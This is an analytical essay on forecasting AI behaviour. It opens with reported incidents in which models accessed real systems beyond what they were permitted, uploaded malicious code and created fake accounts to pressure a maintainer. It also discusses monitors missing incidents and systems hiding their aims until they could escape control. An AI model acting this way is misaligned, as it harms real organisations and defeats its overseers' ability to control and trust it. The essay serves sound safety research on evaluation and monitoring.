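The four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems are the best evidence on whether beliefs about a test affect behaviour. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models appeared to believe that the real targets they attacked were simulated. If that is right, a forecaster could expect the same models to behave well wherever the targets were plainly real.

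Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, mainly because of its experiments on Mythos 5. It showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also restarted the model just before it committed to uploading the malicious package, and edited the preceding text to make the internet look more real. The model then said that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs, as before.

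The model's statements about its situation were therefore a poor guide to its actions. It did respond when Anthropic added an unmistakable statement that the host was live on the public internet. With that line added, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Claude Opus 4.7, another model in the incidents, responded more to signs that it lacked permission than to signs that its target was real. It had recognised that the target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Making the company look more real barely changed how often the model acted against it (69% of runs before, 67% after). A banner prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. A tester who varied only the realism of the scenario would have missed the effect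 of permission.

In the experiments, when Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped immediately in 90% of runs. If it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a test that checked obedience right after an instruction would have greatly overestimated how long the model would follow it.

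A single good outcome can be luck, even in real conditions. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from that point many times, it stopped in only about 5.5% of runs.

To measure such behaviour more systematically, Anthropic built three simulated scenarios. These are the shares of runs in which four of its models did what each scenario was designed to detect:

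| Scenario | Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in a security exercise with no permitted solution | 27% | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave a closed environment during other coding work | 70% | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on a simulated copy of the AI platform Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was three times as likely as Sonnet 4.6 to do serious harm in the security exercise, but less likely to try to leave its environment. Someone who had seen only one of these results would have predicted the other badly. The rates also don't carry over to ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in practice.

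In every run of the security exercise with a severely harmful action, the model had said, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give evidence against discounting such runs for that reason. They re-created AISI's own incident, in which Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and, as AISI (2026) describes, created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. In the re-creation, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results for models from other companies, and recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says it is in one.

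Good behaviour in a simulation is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. Anthropic has some direct evidence that training helps. It continued training a half-finished Mythos 5 with more exercises in respecting limits, and this version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But both scores came from simulations, so awareness may also have contributed.

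Other models' records would have been no better for predicting this behaviour. AISI ran its exercise 122 times with several models, and agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs. According to Anthropic, 9 of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, so the other models together had 1 in 79. A forecaster who used the other models as a reference class would have expected a rate of about 1% for Mythos 5, but its actual rate was 21%.

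Anthropic's release tests gave little warning either. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises in respecting limits and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. None of its tests had included both mixed signals about whether the environment was real and a task with no permitted solution.

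### Situations that nobody can safely test

Some researchers worry most about a situation that no test has included, in which an AI system could permanently escape human control. Suppose a system has a goal that its developers would block. While they can still correct it or shut it down, misbehaving would end its chance of achieving that goal later, so behaving well serves the goal. Its record under supervision would therefore look just like a safe system's, but good behaviour would stop serving the goal once the system could escape control.

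In Srivastava's formula, the opportunity is a trigger with $\varepsilon = 0$. The factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ then equals 1, so the bound stays at $\delta L/4$ however many tests are run. Testers can't just create the real opportunity and watch what happens, because a failure might be irreversible.

One reply is that the argument requires nearly perfect concealment. Suppose a system with hidden aims gives itself away in 1 case out of 10,000. Its chance of getting through 100,000 cases without a slip is about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record of that length would be strong evidence against such a system, provided the graders would notice a slip. The record can't rule out a system that never slips, but assuming that a system never slips is a much stronger claim than assuming it has bad aims. But more capable systems will probably slip less often, so the same record will be weaker evidence against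 hidden aims.

Another reply is that opportunities vary in size. Long before a system could escape control altogether, it will come across unguarded passwords, unmonitored tools and accidental internet access. If it takes larger opportunities more readily than smaller ones, testers can look for that trend. The 2026 incidents offer some support for this, because the models misbehaved openly when an accident gave them the chance. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. But a patient enough system would pass up small opportunities to protect a large one, and the trend would then falsely reassure testers.

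Testers can also stage a fake opportunity. AISI has built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, partly to make its tests harder to recognise. Staging helps only if the system believes the scenario is real, and a system able to escape control might also be good at spotting a fake.

Doubting how an AI system would behave if it could take over does not commit us to the same doubt about a new bank manager with access to the vault. The bank doesn't know how that manager will behave either, but it has records of many other people who had such access, and a fair understanding of what motivates them. Nobody has a record of AI systems that could have taken over and chose not to.

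The argument shows that a clean record is not direct evidence about this situation. It doesn't show that a system is likely to have hidden aims. It also doesn't undermine forecasts for supervised use, as long as the supervision keeps escape impossible.

### Renewing the record

When conditions change, developers can keep a record useful by gradually adding cases from the new conditions. In a staged release, they first give a system to a small share of users and expand its use only if the results are good. If customers' first 10,000 tasks pass without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that a next stage of 100,000 tasks will bring no more than about 30 failures on average. If each stage is $g$ times as large as the clean record before it, the expected number of failures in that stage is at most about $3g$, with the same confidence. A developer who can tolerate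 only 6 expected failures per stage can therefore make each stage at most twice as large as the record before it.

Frequencies observed during a staged release predict later behaviour only if later users resemble earlier ones and the system stays the same. Early users may be enthusiasts who give it different tasks than later users will. The developer can also grant permissions in stages, for instance by letting an agent read files before it may change them, but a clean record of reading files doesn't show how often the agent would make destructive changes. A system that behaves well only until it has enough access would pass every stage before that point.

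Continuous monitoring keeps the record up to date and can reveal some changes quickly. If a developer grades 100,000 conversations a week and a fault's rate doubles from 20 per 100,000 to 40, the increase will usually be distinguishable from chance within a week, but a doubling from 2 to 4 may take months to detect. After the incidents, besides blocking escape attempts as they happen, Anthropic extended its after-the-fact review of transcripts to nearly all the work that agents do inside the company.

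A monitor's accuracy can change along with the system's behaviour. The monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. By contrast, the monitor caught the research-only model's incident only when it could read the model's own remarks about the harm. Running the monitor both ways would have caught both incidents. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Developers who regularly plant known failures among the transcripts can tell whether a fall in alerts comes from better behaviour or from a less sensitive monitor.

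## Checking forecasts against what happened

A developer who keeps monitoring a system after release can use the new data to check earlier forecasts. A forecaster who always states the base rate can be well calibrated but lacks *resolution*, the ability to give different forecasts to cases that turn out to have different failure rates.

Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks. It fails in 11 of the 100 that involve a live database and in 9 of the other 900, which makes 2% overall. Three people had forecast the chance of failure for every task:

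| Forecaster | Database tasks (11% failed) | Other tasks (1% failed) | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 2% | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| Ben | 11% | 1% | 0.0187 | 0.085 |
| Chloe | 40% | 1% | 0.0271 | 0.106 |

Ana always states the base rate and is perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts don't help a company decide which tasks a person should supervise. Ben is calibrated too, and Ben's forecasts point to the 100 tasks that contain more than half of the failures. Chloe separates the tasks exactly as well as Ben but exaggerates the risk of database tasks almost fourfold.

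### Two scoring rules

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast $f$ and the label $z$, so lower is better. To see what contributes to it, group the cases by forecast. Let $n_k$ be the number of cases with forecast $f_k$, $\bar z_k$ the share of them that failed, and $\bar z$ the share of all $N$ cases that failed. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar z_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(\bar z_k-\bar z)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar z(1-\bar z)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

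The uncertainty term is 0.0196 for all three forecasters because it depends only on the outcomes. Ana's other two terms are zero. Ben and Chloe both have a resolution of 0.0009, which improves their scores slightly, but Chloe's miscalibration adds 0.0084 and makes Chloe's score worse than Ana's. The company might still prefer Chloe's forecasts to Ana's. Once it knows that 11% of Chloe's "40%" tasks fail, it can read 40% as 11%, whereas no correction to Ana's forecasts can identify the risky tasks.

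The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of a 2% chance of failure receives a penalty of 0.02 if the task goes well and 3.9 if it fails.

Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters can expect the best score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score, someone with credence $p$ who states $f$ expects a score of

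$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $f = p$.

### Scoring forecasts of rare behaviour

Stating the wrong probability raises the expected Brier score by exactly $(f-p)^2$, which is tiny when $f$ and $p$ are both small. If a behaviour's true rate is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of 1 in 100,000 is a hundred times too low but raises the expected score by only about 0.000001.

The Brier score can rank forecasts of rare failures badly. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 3,000. A forecast of 1 in 1,000 is three times too high and a forecast of 1 in 100,000 is 33 times too low, yet the second has the better expected Brier score because it is closer in absolute terms. The log score ranks them the other way round. When a failure occurs, the penalty is 6.9 for the first forecast and 11.5 for the second. A forecast of zero would receive an infinite penalty, which is a good reason not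 to forecast zero after a test with no failures.

If the forecast is a rate and the failures are common enough to count, the ratio of the forecast to the observed rate is a simpler measure. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 is too low by a factor of two if the observed rate is 20, and so is a forecast of 500 if the observed rate is 1,000. The median errors of about 1.5-fold for OpenAI's simulated deployments are measured this way. The ratio can't be calculated if there were no failures.

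No scoring rule can make up for a shortage of failures. Suppose one forecaster says 1 in 10,000, another says 1 in 1,000, and the next 1,000 independent cases are all clean. The record favours the lower forecast by a factor of only

$$\frac{(1-0.0001)^{1000}}{(1-0.001)^{1000}} \approx \frac{0.905}{0.368} \approx 2.5.$$

Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would now be about 71% confident in the lower one. A single failure among the 1,000 cases would have favoured the higher forecast by a factor of about 4. It takes about 3,300 cases without a failure to favour the lower forecast by a factor of 20, and about 33,000 to favour 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 10,000 by the same factor.

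### The forecaster who predicts no change

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere (2023) warns that "predict no change" might do well only until a change occurs. In Sempere's example, a large catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year takes 50 years on average to happen. Until it happens, forecasters who say 2% have a worse record than those who say roughly zero.

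The log score shows how far a track record can mislead. After 49 years without a catastrophe, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance each year scores better than one who gave it 2%, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. If the catastrophe happens in the fiftieth year, the forecaster who said 2% moves ahead by a factor of about 8, but by then it is too late for the forecast to be much use in preparing.

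Forecasters of AI behaviour face the same problem with far fewer than 50 trials. For GPT-5.4, repeating the previous model's rates worked about as well as OpenAI's simulation did. But if one release in 20 brings a sharp rise in some serious behaviour, there is a 60% chance that ten releases in a row will bring none, in which case a forecaster who always predicts no change will have a perfect record. Ten quiet releases are only 1.6 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% per release as they are if it is 5%, so they are hardly any evidence for the lower forecast over the correct one. They are about 600 times as likely at 5% as at 50%, so they are strong evidence against someone who forecast 50% each time. A quiet record can therefore discredit people who keep predicting imminent disaster, but it can't show that the risk is negligible.

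It would help to know how well a forecaster predicts changes in behaviour, such as GPT-5.4 lying about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It is fairer to choose the test cases in advance, by some sign that change is likely, such as a new training method or new tools. Choosing only cases where behaviour turned out to change would favour anyone who always predicts change. We can then check whether the forecaster gives change a higher probability in the chosen cases, and whether the outcomes justify it.

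Sempere also suspects that people who practise on short-term questions learn habits that work badly on longer-term ones, such as expecting things to change slowly. Good short-term forecasters disagree about AI. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, expected more transformative change than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its survey of existential risk.

### How well people predict models

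People tend to predict that a model will do what a person would do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 Americans to make nine economic choices, such as how much money to share with a stranger. The participants then predicted the average choice OpenAI's GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer.

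For every choice, the participants' average prediction for GPT-4o was much closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. In a prisoner's dilemma, 57% of the participants cooperated and they predicted 51% for GPT-4o, but the true figure was 10%. When they could give away some of 100 tokens and the recipient would get double the amount given, they gave 29 on average and predicted 33 for GPT-4o, which gave 64. Participants with more experience of AI did no better. A second group, asked to predict other people's choices instead, was substantially more accurate.

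The participants also predicted how much of 200 tokens GPT-4o would give away, a choice they hadn't made themselves. Their average prediction was 35% too low, the same proportional error as for the familiar 100-token version, so their mistake seems to have been about the model rather than the particular question.

People who know a chatbot's instructions can still expect it to behave better than it does. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people predicted a chatbot's traits from the instructions they had given it. The predictions correlated with its actual traits, but people overestimated the desirable ones and underestimated how much it would flatter them.

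In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered question. They were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and 63.4% with it. The gain of about 15 answers in 700 may well be chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy also depended on how the question had changed. With the explanation, people were right 84% of the time if only a word like "all" had become "some". If the new question reversed an assumption behind the old one, they were right 40% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

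Studies that use language models as predictors give mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped other models predict its answer to a new question, although the benefit shrank as that question differed from the original in more respects. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations did not help five predictor models anticipate unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Training the models to give better explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

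### Models trained to predict another model's success

A program can learn from a model's record to predict its successes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) did this for 15 language models, using 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. For each model, the researchers trained a simple program to predict success from these ratings and from how easy the question was to guess.

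They measured resolution with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5:

| Basis of the forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 18 demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
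| Average of standard word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A forecaster who states the model's average accuracy for every question is, like Ana, calibrated on familiar tasks but has no resolution on any task. The other methods all do well on familiar tasks and get worse on new benchmarks, where forecasts from word vectors are slightly worse than guessing. Forecasts from demand ratings decline least, probably because the ratings describe what makes a question hard rather than which words it contains. Their calibration also worsened less, with the average gap between forecast and observed success rates growing from 1 to 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with a rise from 4 to 12 for the fine-tuned language model.

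Microsoft's summary of this research, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. In the 2025 paper, the AUROC for GPT-4o is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. AUROC measures how well the predictions rank successes above failures, not the share of predictions that are correct. Always predicting that GPT-4o would succeed would be right 71% of the time.

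A model's performance can differ a great deal even between closely related tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) had models predict various facts about the cases in a dataset, and found that success in predicting one fact often didn't carry over to another in the same dataset. Forecasters with access to the weights can also use a model's activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained simple probes on models' activations just before they answered mathematics and coding questions. The probes could predict success, and what was difficult for models differed systematically from what was difficult for people.

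All these studies predict correct answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to predicting conduct. It infers a model's belief from some of its answers, then uses that belief to predict decisions the researchers had held back. They also tested the method on subjects and ways of posing the question that it had not been fitted to. The predictions were much worse for less capable models, especially in these unfamiliar cases.

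### Asking the model about itself

Models are too optimistic when asked to forecast their own success on coding tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for their chance of success before each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and every model overestimated its success rate. Newer Claude models overestimated less than older ones, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

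*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested self-prediction for a wider range of behaviour, including reward hacking, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. The researchers used six smaller models, as well as Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning. In one test, a model answered questions in various school subjects and a user then disputed its correct answers. The researchers measured how often the model gave in for each subject and compared these rates with predictions. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject.

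These are the average correlations between predicted and measured rates over nine evaluations:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
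| Other models' average predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Asking about itself also biased the predictions. Models given only a description predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. The larger models were no better at predicting their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that people should not be reassured when a model says it would not do something.

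The best predictor of a model's behaviour was how other models had behaved, but its success varied widely. The correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking, where models tend to cheat in the same situations, and −0.09 for one test of whether agents follow a policy. Other models' records are of little help to a developer who mainly needs to know how a model differs from them.

Researchers still dispute whether models have any special knowledge of themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to predict their own answers did better than other models trained to predict the same answers. Critics replied that models generally predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself. The advantage is small, which matters more to a forecaster than the explanation for it. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models'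 predictions correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

### Whether a forecaster can count on being calibrated

A forecaster who always obeys the laws of probability can still be badly calibrated, but can't expect to be. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered such a forecaster, who each day gives the probability of rain for the next day and learns every outcome. Dawid proved that this forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Each forecast uses everything the forecaster knows, so the forecaster expects the errors to average zero whatever has happened so far, and to cancel out over a long enough series. The same is true for any selection of days, such as those after a rainy day, as long as each day is selected before its outcome is known.

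Dawid thought this was a problem for the theory. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the many days for which the forecaster said 30%. The sensible response is to treat future forecasts of 30% as 20%. But the forecaster's 30% was supposed to reflect that poor record already, so correcting it is inconsistent. The forecaster has also given zero probability to lasting miscalibration, which real forecasters plainly suffer from. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities like the output of a statistical program, and modify or replace them when they stop working, even though this breaks the rules of consistency.

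In a comment published with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane found the theorem less troubling. It concerns an infinitely long series, and no finite record determines what happens in the limit. The theorem also requires forecasters to state in advance how they would respond to every possible future discovery, which nobody could do.

Dawid had doubted that any consistent forecasting method could guarantee calibration, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. For any method, Oakes described a world in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast. For example, the real chance is 80% whenever the forecaster says 30%, and 30% whenever the forecaster says 70%. A similar rule covers every other forecast, so the forecaster is always miscalibrated.

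Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed theorems showing that forecasters who don't learn the outcomes as they go should expect to be calibrated on an exchangeable set of events only if they consider the events independent. A developer who forecasts twenty behaviours before a release learns none of the outcomes until afterwards. If a fault in the simulation makes one forecast too low, it may well make others too low, so the twenty results provide less evidence than twenty independent tests would.

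### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of an AI system's behaviour can change the outcome, because developers act on it. Suppose a new model would delete data without approval in 50 of every 100,000 tasks, and its developer will retrain it if the forecast is above 10. Retraining would lower the rate to 2. A forecast of 50 would therefore lead to a rate of 2, and a forecast of 2 would leave the rate at 50. No single number can match the rate that results from forecasting it, much as in Oakes's imaginary world.

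The forecaster can avoid this by forecasting 50 if the developer releases the model unchanged and 2 if the developer retrains it first. To make these forecasts checkable, the forecaster should fix them in writing before anyone sees the outcomes, along with the model version, its instructions and tools, the graders, and the cases that will count. Each forecast is scored only if its condition held. If the developer retrains the model, the forecast of 50 is void and should not be counted as a 25-fold overestimate.

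However, voiding forecasts can distort a forecaster's record. Suppose two behaviours would each occur at a rate of 20 per 100,000, and the forecasts are 40 and 10. If the developer fixes every behaviour with a forecast above 30, the forecast of 40 is voided and only the forecast of 10 is scored. The forecaster then appears to underestimate risk, although one forecast was double the true rate and the other was half of it.

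Sempere points out that nobody can resolve a question about what would have happened without preventive measures. The developer of a language model can come close by keeping the old weights and giving the old and new versions the same replayed tasks with simulated tools. This tests the voided forecast without exposing users to the fault, but the reliability of the result depends on how accurate the simulation is.

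Training can also make a forecast out of date when it isn't meant to correct a model's behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour to improve their self-predictions. The models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.
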